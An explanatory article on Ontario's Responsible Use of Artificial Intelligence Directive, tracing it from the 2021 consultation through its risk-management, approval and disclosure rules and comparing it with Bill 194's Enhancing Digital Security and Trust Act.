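# Ontario's Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Directive

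## From the 2021 consultation to the Directive

The Government of Ontario's *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Directive* (the Directive) is a cabinet-level rule on how the province's ministries and agencies may use artificial intelligence. It took effect on 1 December 2024 and covers both chatbots that answer questions from the public and systems that help decide who can receive a benefit. It applies whether a ministry builds the system, buys it or uses a publicly available tool.

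The government's reasons for the rule are based on how AI differs from other software. An AI system can reach a result by steps that nobody can readily reconstruct, which makes errors hard to find and decisions hard to dispute. It can also reproduce existing biases and so exclude people from services in a discriminatory way. Automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's output even when other information contradicts it, makes both problems worse because a caseworker who defers to a wrong score no longer acts as the last check on it.

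### Who governs whom

The Directive applies to only part of Ontario's public sector. It binds ministries, whose staff make up the Ontario Public Service (OPS), about 55,000 people in 2025. It also binds provincial agencies, such as Supply Ontario, which handles procurement. The province sets up these agencies to do public work outside a ministry, but they still answer to one. The Directive does not bind municipalities, their police services, or the broader public sector, meaning publicly funded bodies such as hospitals, universities and school boards. Teresa Scassa, a law professor at the University of Ottawa who chairs the government's expert group on AI, notes that a separate 2024 statute could apply more widely.

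A directive of this kind comes from Management Board of Cabinet, a committee of ministers that issues administrative rules to the government under the Management Board of Cabinet Act. The legislature does not vote on it first. The committee can amend the directive and can exempt a ministry that shows exceptional circumstances in a written business case. By contrast, the legislature passes a statute after public debate, and only the legislature can change it. Cabinet or a minister makes a regulation under a power granted by statute, and the regulation has the force of law.

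Officials must follow such a rule. Another directive from the same committee, the Government of Ontario's *Agencies and Appointments Directive*, leaves them "no discretion to depart" from its requirements. People outside government are in a weaker position because the AI Directive contains no penalty, names no outside enforcer and creates no new way to appeal a decision. In 2021, three years before the Directive existed, the main dispute was already whether that would be good enough.

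### The alpha principles and the consultation

Ontario began with voluntary guidance. In 2020 the government released six "alpha" principles, using the software term for an early draft. The Government of Ontario's *AI Principles* called for people affected by an automated decision to get meaningful information about its logic and have a process for redress. They also called for someone to be answerable for each system before it goes live, and for humans to be able to halt it completely. But the government only encouraged teams to adopt as much of this as possible. Ontario made a 2021–2022 commitment to the Open Government Partnership, an international body through which governments make transparency pledges. According to the Partnership's *Guide implementation of Ontario's Alpha Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance through public consultation*, which describes that commitment, algorithms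 were increasingly in use and Ontario had "no official guidance" for them.

The public consultation ran for four weeks, from 7 May to 4 June 2021. As the Government of Ontario's *Consultation* (2021) records, it put forward three draft commitments:

- **No AI in secret.** The government would be open about how, when and why it used algorithms, and people could contest a decision if there was an error.
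- **AI use Ontarians can trust.** Rules proportionate to risk would be in place before the technology was in use.
- **AI that serves all Ontarians.** Vendors would have to meet high standards, and people would have clear paths to challenge outcomes and other ways to get a service if they did not want to deal with AI.

The government reported that respondents wanted an inventory of the tools in use, human intervention where a decision could seriously affect someone's life, regular audits, and the same rules for contractors as for ministries. A survey also asked them to rank possible actions under each commitment. Under "no AI in secret", the right to contest or opt out ranked above disclosure. Under the third commitment, assessing whether to prohibit some uses on vulnerable groups ranked second. The government published the order but not the number of respondents or the margins, so the rankings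 are weak evidence of what Ontarians as a whole thought. The Canadian Civil Liberties Association refused to rank the actions, arguing that all of them were necessary and that dropping the lower-ranked ones would weaken the whole.

The government illustrated its summary with unattributed quotations. Two match passages in the submissions of the Law Commission of Ontario and the Ontario Human Rights Commission. The second begins "Set out in the legislation and Framework", so the government's own summary includes a call for legislation.

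### What the submissions asked for

The Law Commission of Ontario, the province's law reform agency, made the fullest case for a statute in *Ontario's Trustworthy AI Framework* (2021). It argued that legislation would give every public body consistent direction, expose later changes to legislative and public review, and create legal accountability in proportion to the rights at stake. Guidelines, directives and "playbooks", it said, could supplement legal duties but not replace them. Ministries eventually received a directive, with an AI Playbook to explain it.

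The Law Commission distrusted soft law partly because compliance with it is voluntary. That objection does not apply to a cabinet directive, which is mandatory, and the commission itself treated the federal government's Directive on Automated Decision-Making as an important benchmark. Its other objections still apply, because ministers can rewrite a cabinet directive without the legislature, and the directive gives people harmed by an AI system no new legal claim.

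Two other bodies wanted binding law. The Canadian Civil Liberties Association's *Consultation Submission regarding Ontario's Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2021) treated guidance as a support for legislation, never a substitute, and asked for a legal right to object to automated decisions and to have a human intervene. The Ontario Human Rights Commission's *Submission on Ontario's Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (AI) Framework* (2021) called for a statute that would cover municipalities, policing, education and health care as well as the province. The Commission could point to a 2020 review of the Peel District School Board, which had found that the board vetted prospective teachers with an algorithm that favoured people who resembled earlier successful hires and appeared to screen out qualified racialized candidates. School boards belong to the broader public sector,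 so the Directive would not cover the same practice today.

The Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario, who oversees the province's access and privacy laws, focused on oversight in *IPC Comments on the Ontario Government's Consultation on Ontario's Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2021) and did not press for a new AI statute. The Commissioner wanted an independent body to be able to audit AI systems on its own initiative and offer redress to individuals, because people who receive a bad decision cannot also be solely responsible for detecting systemic bias. The Commissioner did not specify which body should do this, but suggested building the model around existing ones such as the Commissioner's own office, the Human Rights Commission and the Ombudsman. The comments also called for a separate commitment to accountability, with a designated AI official in each institution and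 a protected channel for whistleblowers.

The Human Rights Commission also wanted an independent monitoring body with jurisdiction to hold the government to account, and the Law Commission said the statute should include independent oversight. The Civil Liberties Association asked for mandatory audits and an enforcement regime with consequences for non-compliance.

Two Toronto research institutes took a different position in a joint letter, *Response to Consultation on Ontario's Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (AI) Framework* (2021). The Vector Institute is an AI research centre that the province partly funds, and the Schwartz Reisman Institute studies technology and society at the University of Toronto. They favoured regular audits of systems already in operation over exhaustive reviews beforehand, because so much about a new system's effects is unknown at the start. They saw a large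 role for independent private certifiers and wanted a legal framework to encourage them, but did not ask for a public oversight body. The Civil Liberties Association was warier of certification. It warned that standards written by those who must follow them are often too weak, and that self-certification would not be enough.

The submissions disagreed outright about bans, and the disagreement involved the European Commission's proposal for an AI regulation, which was then a few weeks old and listed high-risk uses. The Law Commission wanted Ontario to adopt that list at once. It said that until a statute was in place, the province should not buy or deploy AI for purposes such as facial recognition, benefit eligibility, law enforcement or the courts, and that systems already running should not be exempt from the eventual rules. The Civil Liberties Association wanted to prohibit AI that manipulates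 people or exploits vulnerable groups, as well as police use of facial recognition for mass surveillance. The Human Rights Commission asked for strict limits on tracking, biometrics and data collection that cause harm or infringe rights. The Privacy Commissioner encouraged the government to consider at least temporary prohibitions wherever AI might seriously damage human rights, not only where vulnerable groups faced extreme risk.

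Vector and Schwartz Reisman thought the European list was a mistake. They argued that education, credit and policing all involve high-stakes decisions, but not every use of AI in those fields carries a high risk of large-scale harm, and that a fixed list written without evidence from practice would become outdated. They proposed testing the framework on a few well-defined kinds of decision and measuring the results. This is a good argument against a permanent list, but a weaker one against the Law Commission's moratorium, which was meant to last only until the legislature acted.

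The rights and law reform bodies agreed most closely on disclosure. The Human Rights Commission asked for a mandatory public catalogue of every AI system the government used, and the Law Commission asked for mandatory registers and published impact assessments. The Civil Liberties Association wanted a published assessment to be a legal precondition for using AI at all, while the Privacy Commissioner would have accepted summaries where full publication was not feasible. Of these requests, the Directive most clearly adopted the catalogue, in the form of a public list of AI uses.

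### From framework to Directive

Under its Open Government commitment, the government planned to change existing governance rules by December 2021 and to have an adoption plan by April 2022. The Directive came into force in December 2024, three years after the first deadline.

On 25 May 2023, the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario and the Ontario Human Rights Commission (2023) issued a joint statement that commended the 2021 proposals as a foundation and urged the government to put effective guardrails in place. The Canadian Press reported in *Ontario urged to develop guardrails on public sector use of AI* (2023) that they called it urgent to establish a "binding set of robust and granular rules". This was a firmer position than the Commissioner had taken in 2021.

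The Trustworthy AI Framework followed in September 2023, according to the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026). It is an umbrella for policies and guidance, and the Directive later became part of it. The Framework kept the three commitments of 2021 as its "priorities", but the explanation of "AI that serves all" later changed. Before the Directive, the Government of Ontario's web page *Ontario's Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (AI) Framework* described it as a guarantee of processes to "challenge" decisions made with AI. The current version promises processes to "learn more about" such decisions. The new wording fits the Directive, under which people can seek information about the use of AI but gain no new avenue of review. It also drops the process for challenging decisions, which survey respondents had ranked first under "no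 AI in secret".

An AI Expert Working Group advises the government on the framework and on responsible use. The Law Commission had asked for an expert task force in 2021, but it wanted one that would also help turn the commitments into legislation. Scassa chairs the working group, and its eight other members are professors, executives from technology companies and institutes, and an intellectual property lawyer. One member is Vector's chief operations and finance officer. Nobody on the published list comes from the Privacy Commissioner's office, the Human Rights Commission, the Law Commission or the Civil Liberties Association.

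In November 2024 the Ministry of Public and Business Service Delivery and Procurement, which is responsible for the Directive, launched an AI strategy for the OPS called "Industrialize Artificial Intelligence Across Ontario". The Auditor General of Ontario lists its four priorities as better services, more AI talent and literacy among staff, shared technology at scale, and governance. Bill 194, which allows binding AI regulations for the wider public sector, received royal assent on 25 November, according to the Government of Ontario's *Ontario Broader Public Sector Cyber Security Strategy Report*. The Directive took effect six days later. The timing suggests that ministers saw the Directive mainly as a condition for greatly expanding the use of AI, rather than as a way to limit it.

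### Was Ontario first?

The Government of Ontario wrongly states on its framework page that no other province or territory set "guardrails" for responsible public-sector AI before Ontario did. The comparison has to exclude the federal government, whose directive on automated decisions is older.

Quebec's minister of cybersecurity and digital technology, Éric Caire, signed an order on public bodies' use of AI on 28 February 2024, nine months before Ontario's Directive took effect. The Gazette officielle du Québec published it on 13 March as *Arrêté numéro 2024-01 du ministre de la Cybersécurité et du Numérique* (2024). The order requires public bodies to declare every AI system, project or initiative to the government's chief information officer. Each declaration must give the purpose and justification, the kind of data involved, the people served and, where applicable, the estimated costs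 and expected benefits. The first declarations were due by 15 June 2024, and public bodies must file them every year. They must also carry out any recommendation that the minister or the chief information officer makes about an AI project, and the government can audit their compliance. The order applies to systems that a body already held on the day of signature, whereas Ontario left the treatment of older systems to later policies and guidance.

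A second order, dated 27 June 2024, added ten principles. The Gazette officielle du Québec's *Arrêté numéro 2024-02 du ministre de la Cybersécurité et du Numérique* (2024) requires public bodies to tell citizens clearly when they use AI, to explain decisions that concern them, and to set up controls that include human supervision or validation. The principles also apply to suppliers and cover every stage of a system's life. Much of this resembles the six principles Ontario adopted in December.

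Ontario's Directive combines a sequence of steps for assessing and controlling risk with a published list of uses, and on both points it went further than Quebec had by the end of 2024. Neither Quebec order sets out such a sequence. The first order sends declarations to an official and does not itself require their publication, although *Le gouvernement du Québec en action pour une administration publique accessible* (2024), from the Ministère de la Cybersécurité et du Numérique, presented the duty as a response to a call for a public register.

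## What the Directive requires

### What counts as a use of AI

The Directive's duties apply to each "use case", meaning the application of an AI system to a particular policy, program or service. A ministry or provincial agency has a use case when it uses AI to help develop a policy, deliver a program or make a decision, even if the tool is a free chatbot in a browser. One chatbot that drafts briefing notes for one branch and answers questions from the public for another would therefore probably count as two use cases, with different risks.

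The Government of Ontario defines an AI system as a machine-based system that "makes inferences" from the data it receives to produce results such as predictions, recommendations, decisions or new content, whether or not its objectives are stated. The definition follows one from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly wealthy countries. It is broad enough to cover a chatbot, a fraud model or a tool that ranks job applications. A program that only checks whether an applicant is over 65 arguably makes no inferences, so it would fall outside the Directive even though it can refuse someone a benefit.

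The Directive sets no deadline for ministries to assess the AI they were already using when it took effect. Operational policies and guidance "may" explain how the requirements apply to those uses. The Government of Ontario mentions additional policies, guidance and processes on its framework page but does not set them out there.

### The six principles

Six principles guide how ministries and agencies apply the rules:

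1. AI should benefit the people of Ontario, and ministries should consider the needs of those who use a service or feel its effects.
2. AI use should be justified and in proportion to a well-defined problem, and the system should work as intended throughout its life.
3. AI use should be safe and secure and should protect privacy.
4. AI use should respect human rights and should not discriminate.
5. AI use should be transparent, with meaningful explanations of decisions.
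6. Someone should be accountable for each system, with continuing human oversight and a ready way for the public and staff to raise concerns.

Deputy ministers, the senior public servants who run ministries, must make sure their staff put these principles into practice. According to the Auditor General of Ontario, ministries must also show how a proposed system complies with them.

Some of the principles go further than the specific duties. The fifth principle refers to explanations of decisions, but the corresponding duty is only to give people a way to seek information about the use of AI. The sixth calls for human oversight and a process to raise concerns, but no duty reserves any decision for a human or requires a complaints procedure. A ministry could therefore meet every specific duty and still fall short of a principle, and nobody outside government could make it do better.

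### Five steps of risk management

A ministry must carry out AI risk management when it is "seeking to use" a system. The process has five steps:

1. The ministry documents the problem it wants AI to solve and decides whether using AI is justified.
2. It identifies the risks.
3. It assesses them and determines the risk level of the use.
4. It chooses controls in proportion to that level and applies them.
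5. It monitors the use, keeps the assessment up to date and reapplies controls where necessary.

The first step can end a project, since the principles call for a "problem-first, rather than technology-first, approach". The third step most affects what follows because the risk level determines how strong the controls should be. The Directive gives no scale for setting that level and does not specify how often a ministry must repeat the assessment under step five.

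The Directive takes its definition of risk from the government's general rules for managing risk, which define it as the effect of uncertainty on objectives and include opportunities as well as threats. What counts as a risk therefore depends on a program's objectives. A wrongly refused benefit clearly counts if those objectives include fair treatment, but less clearly if the main objective is to process applications quickly. The human rights principle should correct for this, but ministries have to connect it to the definition of risk themselves.

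Two older processes continue alongside the five steps. A privacy impact assessment examines how a program collects, uses and discloses personal information. A threat risk assessment checks for cyber security weaknesses before a system goes live or changes significantly. AI risk management does not replace either assessment, and a ministry cannot use one process as proof that it has completed another.

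### How a project gets approved

The Directive requires "IT and digital governance processes" to validate a ministry's risk management but does not name the bodies involved. In practice, according to the Auditor General of Ontario, associate deputy ministers work with their chief information officers to identify a need for AI, state the expected results and assess the risks. They help draft the AI Workbook, a form for planning and evaluating the system, and use the AI Playbook as a guide to each requirement.

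The ministry submits the Workbook to the AI Executive Steering Committee, which the government established in December 2024. The committee checks the proposal against the government's AI strategy, evaluates the risks, considers whether the system could work on a larger scale and reviews the proposed performance measures. If the committee endorses the project, the Information Technology Executive Leadership Council, which sets priorities for government technology, decides whether to approve it.

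The last stage is tracking the project after endorsement. The auditor found that the Ministry of Public and Business Service Delivery and Procurement (the Ministry) had not yet established roles and responsibilities, guidelines or timelines for this stage. Individual ministries still have to monitor their systems under step five, but the Ministry had not defined who would check that they do. This gap is serious because a model can pass its first review and then perform worse when the applicants or the data change.

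The steering committee also combines two roles, evaluating risks and helping the Ministry fulfil an AI mandate that includes spreading the technology across government. This need not make its reviews lax, but it means no stage of the process is handled by a body whose only job is to look for problems.

Some of the most concrete standards that officials apply to AI systems are not in the Directive's published text. The auditor lists three of these as "AI Directive requirements": ministries must select products trained on relevant data, choose products that can describe their reasoning or confidence, and validate the output with diverse users. The auditor attributes the list to the Ministry, so it probably comes from the Playbook or the Workbook.

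### What ministries must disclose

Each year, every ministry must report to the Ministry on its AI use cases, its risk management and the risks it has identified. Management Board of Cabinet then receives an annual report that lists AI uses across the government and their risks. The Directive does not require anyone to publish these reports.

The Government of Ontario publishes a list, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) use cases in the Ontario Public Service*, with fields for each system's name, ministry, description, launch date, capabilities, users and data, and for whether it is autonomous and has a human in the loop. The list has no field for risk level or controls, so readers can't tell from it how risky the ministry judged a system to be.

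The government also leaves off the list systems still in planning or design, systems that follow fixed rules without learning or making complex decisions, and uses that the law forbids it to disclose. Systems deployed in an emergency should appear only once the emergency is over. The government also omits sensitive uses when expert assessors, such as lawyers, find that disclosure would reveal information exempt under the Freedom of Information and Protection of Privacy Act (FIPPA), the province's access and privacy law. The exemptions cover matters such as security, law enforcement and commercial sensitivity. Some secrecy is reasonable, but people also have strong reasons to know about AI in law enforcement.

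Further duties apply when people deal directly with an AI service, such as a chatbot, or when AI is "involved" in a decision that directly affects a member of the public, even if it only makes recommendations to a caseworker. In both situations, the ministry must publicly disclose the use of AI as part of the service and provide an accessible way to ask about it. The Directive does not specify the wording or timing of the disclosure, or require a personal notice to each applicant.

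These requirements do not add a right of review to the appeals that existing legislation gives people. The contact point may help them prepare an appeal, but the Directive does not require whoever answers their questions to reconsider the decision.

### How the rules differ for provincial agencies

Provincial agencies must follow the same five steps as ministries and make the same disclosures when the public interacts with AI or when AI is used to help make decisions about people. The main difference is that agencies run more of the process themselves. Each agency head must set up an approvals process based on risk level, so one agency could require board approval for a project while another lets a manager approve a similar one.

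Agencies must publish their own lists of AI uses, which the government's central list does not include. They report to the ministry responsible for them under existing rules, rather than directly to the Ministry. They must also keep records of their risk assessments and controls. The Directive states this duty explicitly only for agencies, but ministries also need written records to complete the Workbook and report each year.

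### Who answers for what

The Directive divides responsibility among many officials:

| Who | Main responsibility |
|---|---|
| Deputy ministers and agency heads | Put the principles and requirements into practice and make sure staff know their duties |
| Ministry and agency executives | Manage the AI risks of systems specific to their programs |
| Infrastructure Technology Services and the government's IT clusters | Manage the AI risks of systems that ministries share |
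| Associate Deputy Minister, Policy, Archives and Data | Maintain and review the Directive, write policies and support training |
| Corporate Chief Information Officer | Write technical policies, advise on where AI could be valuable and report yearly on uses and risks |
| Chief Information Security Officer | Identify security controls and see that they are in place, or that someone has documented and accepted the remaining risk |
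| Office of the Chief Risk Officer | Oversee risk management across the government and share risk information |
| Management Board of Cabinet | Approve exemptions and changes to the Directive |

Responsibility is fairly clear for any one program. The executive in charge manages the risk, and the deputy minister is responsible for the whole ministry's compliance. Responsibility is less clear for a shared tool. The IT staff who provide the tool must manage its risks, but the staff who use it in a particular program may be the only ones who can see that it is treating some clients badly.

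A ministry or agency that wants an exemption from part or all of the Directive must consult the Ministry before it takes a business case to Management Board. The Directive does not require the government to publish exemptions, so the public might not know about them.

The Chief Information Security Officer has the most direct power, and can block or stop any activity that poses an imminent security risk of significant impact and investigate possible breaches. No official has a similar express power over a system that discriminates or makes too many mistakes. A deputy minister could presumably order staff to stop using such a system, but the deputy minister's own ministry would have chosen and defended it.

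### A hypothetical benefit decision

Suppose a ministry wants to buy a model that reads applications for a low-income benefit and recommends approval or refusal to a caseworker. This would be a use case under the Directive even if the caseworker had the final say, because AI would still be used in making that decision.

The team starts by documenting the backlog and asking whether AI is justified. If most delays come from missing documents, a better application form might solve the problem, and the project should end there. If the project continues, the team identifies three risks: the model might produce wrong results for people with irregular pay, caseworkers might accept its recommendations without reading the file, and the vendor might mishandle personal information. The team rates the use as high risk.

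The team then decides to test the model on past applications from different groups, have a second caseworker read every recommended refusal, and forbid the vendor from using applicants' data for training. These controls are the team's choice, so another ministry could rate the same tool as medium risk, skip the second caseworker and still complete all five steps.

The team also completes the privacy and threat assessments and submits the Workbook. The steering committee endorses the project and the leadership council approves it. After launch, the team finds that the model recommends refusing seasonal workers unusually often, so it updates the risk assessment and tightens the controls. Each year the ministry reports its use of the tool and the risks. It also works with the Ministry to put the tool on the public list. The application page discloses that AI helps assess claims and gives a phone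 number and email address for questions.

The deputy minister is accountable for all of this, and the ministry would need an exemption from Management Board to skip any of it. If the vendor's system began to leak files, the Chief Information Security Officer could shut it off. A provincial agency with the same tool would use its own approvals process, include the tool in its own published list and report to its ministry.

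If the ministry refuses a seasonal worker a benefit, she can learn that AI played a part and ask how the ministry uses it. The Directive does not entitle her to see what the model recommended in her case or to have another person decide it again. She can use any appeal that the law behind the benefit gives her, but the Directive does not add one.

### What the text leaves open

The team in the example had to choose its own risk level because the Directive contains no risk levels or thresholds. The Workbook may contain some, but outsiders cannot use the Directive to check whether a ministry rated a system too low. This weakens the whole process, because the controls are supposed to match the rating.

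The federal government publishes its risk scale. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires departments to complete the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, which has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. The score puts a system at one of four impact levels: little or no impact (up to 25%), moderate (26–50%), high (51–75%) or very high (76–100%). Requirements for peer review and human involvement increase with the level, and departments must publish the results. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the federal directive covers only decisions that can affect legal rights, privileges or interests, which makes it narrower than Ontario's in that respect. But it also applies to some systems that do not use AI.

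Ontario's Directive does not ban any use of AI. A ministry could propose facial recognition or a score that predicts fraud, and the proposal would go through the same five steps as a tool that summarizes meetings. The Auditor General of Ontario noted that the Ministry had not identified any prohibited practices, although a 2024 statute allows bans by regulation. The auditor also found no requirement to consider energy use, carbon emissions or green procurement when adopting AI.

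The Directive has no penalties and no outside enforcer, so compliance is left to the ordinary chain of command. In January 2026, the province's privacy and human rights commissioners compared their own principles with the Directive's in a letter to the head of the public service, *IPC-OHRC Principles and the OPS AI Directive* (Ontario Human Rights Commission, 2026). They presented the two documents as complementary, but theirs asks for considerably more. Under their principles, institutions would verify a system's performance independently instead of relying on the vendor's assurances. People could ask for a review of lower-risk automated decisions and choose a human decision-maker in high-risk ones, and an independent body could order corrections.

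Patricia Kosseim, the privacy commissioner, was blunter in public. Global News reported her view that the government had only "high-level principles" in place. Her description leaves out the Directive's mandatory steps, annual reports and disclosure, but it is fairer on the questions that would matter most to the refused applicant, such as how much risk is too much and who can overrule the ministry.

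The Directive's review would be an obvious time to settle some of this. The Associate Deputy Minister for Policy, Archives and Data must review the Directive at least every two years and recommend any changes, which made the first review due by 1 December 2026. There is no public sign that it has happened. Neither the Government of Ontario's overview page, *Using AI to better serve people in Ontario*, nor the framework page mentions a review. But the Directive does not require the government to publish the findings, so officials may have completed the review without announcing it.

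## How the Directive relates to Bill 194

The Directive applies only to ministries and provincial agencies. Bill 194 lets the Ontario cabinet make binding AI rules for ministries and for most public bodies the Directive does not cover. In the two years since the bill became law, cabinet has used it to regulate cyber security and student data but has issued no rules on AI. A university or city that uses AI today therefore has no AI duties under either the Directive or the statute.

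### From bill to statute

Todd McCarthy, the minister then in charge of the Ministry, tabled the bill on 13 May 2024. According to a committee transcript from the Legislative Assembly of Ontario (2024), the main debate began on 28 May and ended on 22 October, after a long summer recess. The committee held its first hearing on the bill on 14 November and closed written submissions the next evening. The bill received royal assent on 25 November.

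In *Ontario’s new public sector cybersecurity and AI law now in force*, Cardy (2025), a privacy lawyer at the firm Dentons, found only one notable difference between the first draft of Bill 194 and the final version, an exemption for the Legislative Assembly. Cardy added that the final bill did not address the privacy commissioner's concerns.

The Government of Ontario's *Strengthening Cyber Security and Building Trust in the Public Sector Act, 2024* (2024) has two parts. The first creates the Enhancing Digital Security and Trust Act (EDSTA), which deals with cyber security, AI and children's digital information. The second amends FIPPA. Institutions under FIPPA must now assess privacy risks in writing before they collect personal information, unless a regulation says otherwise. They must also notify the privacy commissioner and the people affected when a breach creates a real risk of significant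 harm. The commissioner can review an institution's privacy practices after a complaint or for other good reason. The bill did not amend the separate privacy law for municipal bodies.

The FIPPA amendments currently constrain a ministry's use of AI more than EDSTA does, although they are not specific to AI. Since 1 July 2025, a ministry that wants to collect personal information for an AI model has been required by statute to assess the privacy risks, while EDSTA's AI sections do not yet require anything of it.

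### What EDSTA says about AI

The Government of Ontario's *Enhancing Digital Security and Trust Act, 2024* (2024) covers AI in sections 5 to 8. Section 1 defines an AI system almost exactly as the Directive does, and covers the same range of built, bought and publicly available tools. But the Act also lets cabinet add other systems to the definition, so a regulation could cover a simple program that refuses benefits by a fixed rule, which the Directive probably does not.

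Under section 5, a public body that uses or intends to use AI would have to:

- give the public information about that use;
- develop and follow an accountability framework;
- take steps to manage the risks;
- meet any other requirements in the regulations;
- avoid any use that the regulations prohibit.

Section 6 would require a body to disclose information when it uses AI in certain circumstances, and to have a person who oversees the system and can provide more information about it.

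All of this depends on the word "prescribed", which in a statute means that a regulation has to supply the detail. For section 5 to bind a hospital that uses a model to rank emergency patients, cabinet would have to name both hospitals and that kind of use in a regulation. It would also have to say what the hospital must publish, record or do, because the section itself specifies almost nothing. Cardy wrote in January 2025 that public bodies "must" assess their compliance by reducing AI risks and developing AI policies. These were sensible preparations, but the Act did not require anyone to make them.

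Under section 7, cabinet can make regulations that set the contents of an accountability framework, assign roles to particular officials and require records for each phase of a system's use. The regulations can also excuse bodies from informing the public in specified circumstances. Under section 8, the minister alone can set technical standards and choose who must follow them.

A regulation could go well beyond the Directive in two respects. The first is human oversight, which the Directive treats as a principle and section 6 could make a legal duty. How much that would help depends on how the regulation defines oversight, which could mean anything from approving every decision to skimming a monthly report.

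Bill 194 also lets cabinet ban a use of AI outright or allow a system only for specified purposes, whereas the Directive does not prohibit any use. No regulation has used this power, and the Ministry had not identified anything to prohibit when the Auditor General reported in May 2026. A ban would apply only to the bodies that cabinet named.

It is also unclear how far the power extends to policing, where calls for bans have been strongest. EDSTA covers any institution under the provincial and municipal privacy laws, along with children's aid societies and school boards. *Ontario Bill 194* (Tessono, Gibson and colleagues, 2024), a brief from the Dais policy institute at Toronto Metropolitan University, counts police service boards among the bodies covered. In its *Submission To Government of Ontario Bill 194 Consultations* (2024), the Law Commission of Ontario argued instead that the bill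 excluded AI in criminal justice and the courts. It asked the legislature to name police services, courts and tribunals in the definition, but the legislature did not.

### The Act and the Directive compared

| | The Directive | EDSTA's AI sections |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | An administrative rule that officials must follow | A statute, with regulations that have the force of law |
| Who is covered | All ministries and provincial agencies | Whichever public bodies a regulation names, potentially including ministries, hospitals, municipalities and school boards |
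| What it requires now | Risk management, yearly reports, a public list and disclosure | Nothing until an AI regulation exists |
| Who can change it | Management Board of Cabinet | The legislature for the Act, cabinet or the minister for the regulations |
| What happens on a breach | Senior officials deal with it internally | No penalty, and the resulting decisions remain valid |

The Directive's authority comes from the Management Board of Cabinet Act, not EDSTA, so it would remain in force if the legislature repealed EDSTA. The two differ less than the words "statute" and "directive" suggest, because ministers control nearly all of the substance in both. Changing section 5 of EDSTA would require a vote in the legislature, but deciding which hospitals it covers and what they must do would not.

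A breach of a future AI regulation would have limited consequences. Under section 12, the Act creates no private law duty of care, which a person normally has to prove to sue for negligence. Under section 13, a failure to comply does not affect the validity of any decision. Suppose a regulation required a person to oversee AI in benefit decisions, and a ministry used a model without that oversight. A seasonal worker who was refused benefits could not have the refusal set aside merely because the ministry had broken the regulation. She would need another ground, such as an appeal under the benefit law. A court could presumably still order the ministry to follow the regulation in future, which is the main thing a regulation would add to the Directive.

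Under section 14, if EDSTA or its regulations conflict with another Act or regulation, the other one prevails. Tessono and colleagues feared that sections 13 and 14 together would give public bodies considerable room not to comply. Their concern is better founded for section 13, because section 14 matters only when two laws conflict. Section 14 also protects people, because an AI regulation could not override FIPPA or the Human Rights Code.

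Under section 15, a Management Board directive prevails over a directive issued under EDSTA, but not over the Act itself. The minister can issue directives under the Act only on cyber security and on digital technology for children, not on AI in general. The section therefore does not settle which would prevail if the AI Directive conflicted with an AI regulation. The regulation probably would, since it has the force of law. A ministry could usually satisfy both by following the stricter one. An exemption from the Directive would not excuse the ministry from the regulation.

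### What is in force

The Government of Ontario's *Order in Council 361/2025* (2025) brought sections 1 to 16 of EDSTA into force on 29 January 2025, including the AI provisions in sections 5 to 8. However, no regulation yet applies those AI provisions to anyone.

In April 2026 Christopher Parsons, the privacy commissioner's director of research and technology, told a conference that EDSTA was "no more than an empty shell" (Urosevic, 2026, *Ontario’s AI Law is an ‘empty shell’, privacy watchdog warns*). He also called the law a laudable effort, but said the key protections would have to come from regulations or standards.

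The Government of Ontario's *Enhancing Digital Security and Trust Act* web page describes the first two regulations, which took effect on 1 July 2026. Ontario Regulation 51/26 requires hospitals, colleges, universities, school boards and children's aid societies to give the Ministry a contact person for cyber security, assess their defences every two years and report critical incidents within 72 hours of confirming them. Ontario Regulation 52/26 covers only school boards, which must send a plain-language notice when they share a student's personal digital information with a third-party application. This requirement applies whether or not the application uses AI, so a board that shared students' data with an AI tutoring app would have to send the notice.

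In July 2026 the page listed no regulation on AI, but it suggested that other organizations could use the Directive's principles to write their own AI policies. For hospitals and cities, the Directive is therefore the kind of voluntary guidance that the Law Commission warned against in 2021. In August the Government of Ontario was still promising to consult on "potential requirements for the broader public sector".

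The province's AI Industrial Strategy, released on 30 November 2026, is mainly a plan for growth, with a target of 65% of businesses using AI by 2031. In *Ontario AI Industrial Strategy* (2026), the Canadian Shield Institute, a think tank, reports that the plan refers to forthcoming frameworks for privacy, cyber security and responsible AI use, but it found no legislative commitment to govern AI. This need not matter for the public sector, because cabinet already has the power it needs under EDSTA. Whether the promised framework on responsible use becomes a regulation or remains guidance matters more, and nothing in the institute's account suggests a regulation.

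### Should the rules be in the statute?

McCarthy defended the use of regulations by telling the committee that AI and cyber attacks change so quickly that the government has to be "nimble and agile". Regulations would also allow different requirements for different sectors, starting with school boards, hospitals and children's aid societies. The minister promised to consult experts and the privacy commissioner and to post proposed regulations on a public registry. The argument for speed has some merit, since detailed rules written in 2021, when the province first consulted on AI, would have predated ChatGPT.

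Chris Glover, an opposition member, replied that the bill used the word "regulation" 52 times and "transparency" once, and that ministers would make the real decisions "behind closed doors". Glover asked for the bill to include a statement on human rights. McCarthy answered that the bill already built on the province's Trustworthy AI Framework, whose core principles include "no AI in secret" and human judgment. The bill's text does not support that answer. The preamble calls for responsible, transparent, accountable and secure AI that protects privacy, but neither it nor EDSTA mentions human rights. Human oversight appears only in section 6, for bodies that cabinet has yet to name.

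The critics accepted more of the government's argument than this exchange suggests. The *Written Submission on Bill 194* (2024) by Ontario's Information and Privacy Commissioner, Patricia Kosseim, called it "understandable" to leave much of the detail to regulations when the technology changes so fast, but objected to leaving the basic values to regulations too. Since a preamble has no legal force, Kosseim wanted a purpose clause stating that AI systems must be valid, reliable and safe, protect privacy and affirm human rights. The submission also asked for mandatory public consultation before any regulation, which would have made McCarthy's promise a legal duty. It used the term "self-governing model" for a regime in which the government oversees its own compliance, and asked for independent enforcement. It warned that the federal government had also left the substance of its proposed AI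 law to regulations, and had to change course after heavy criticism.

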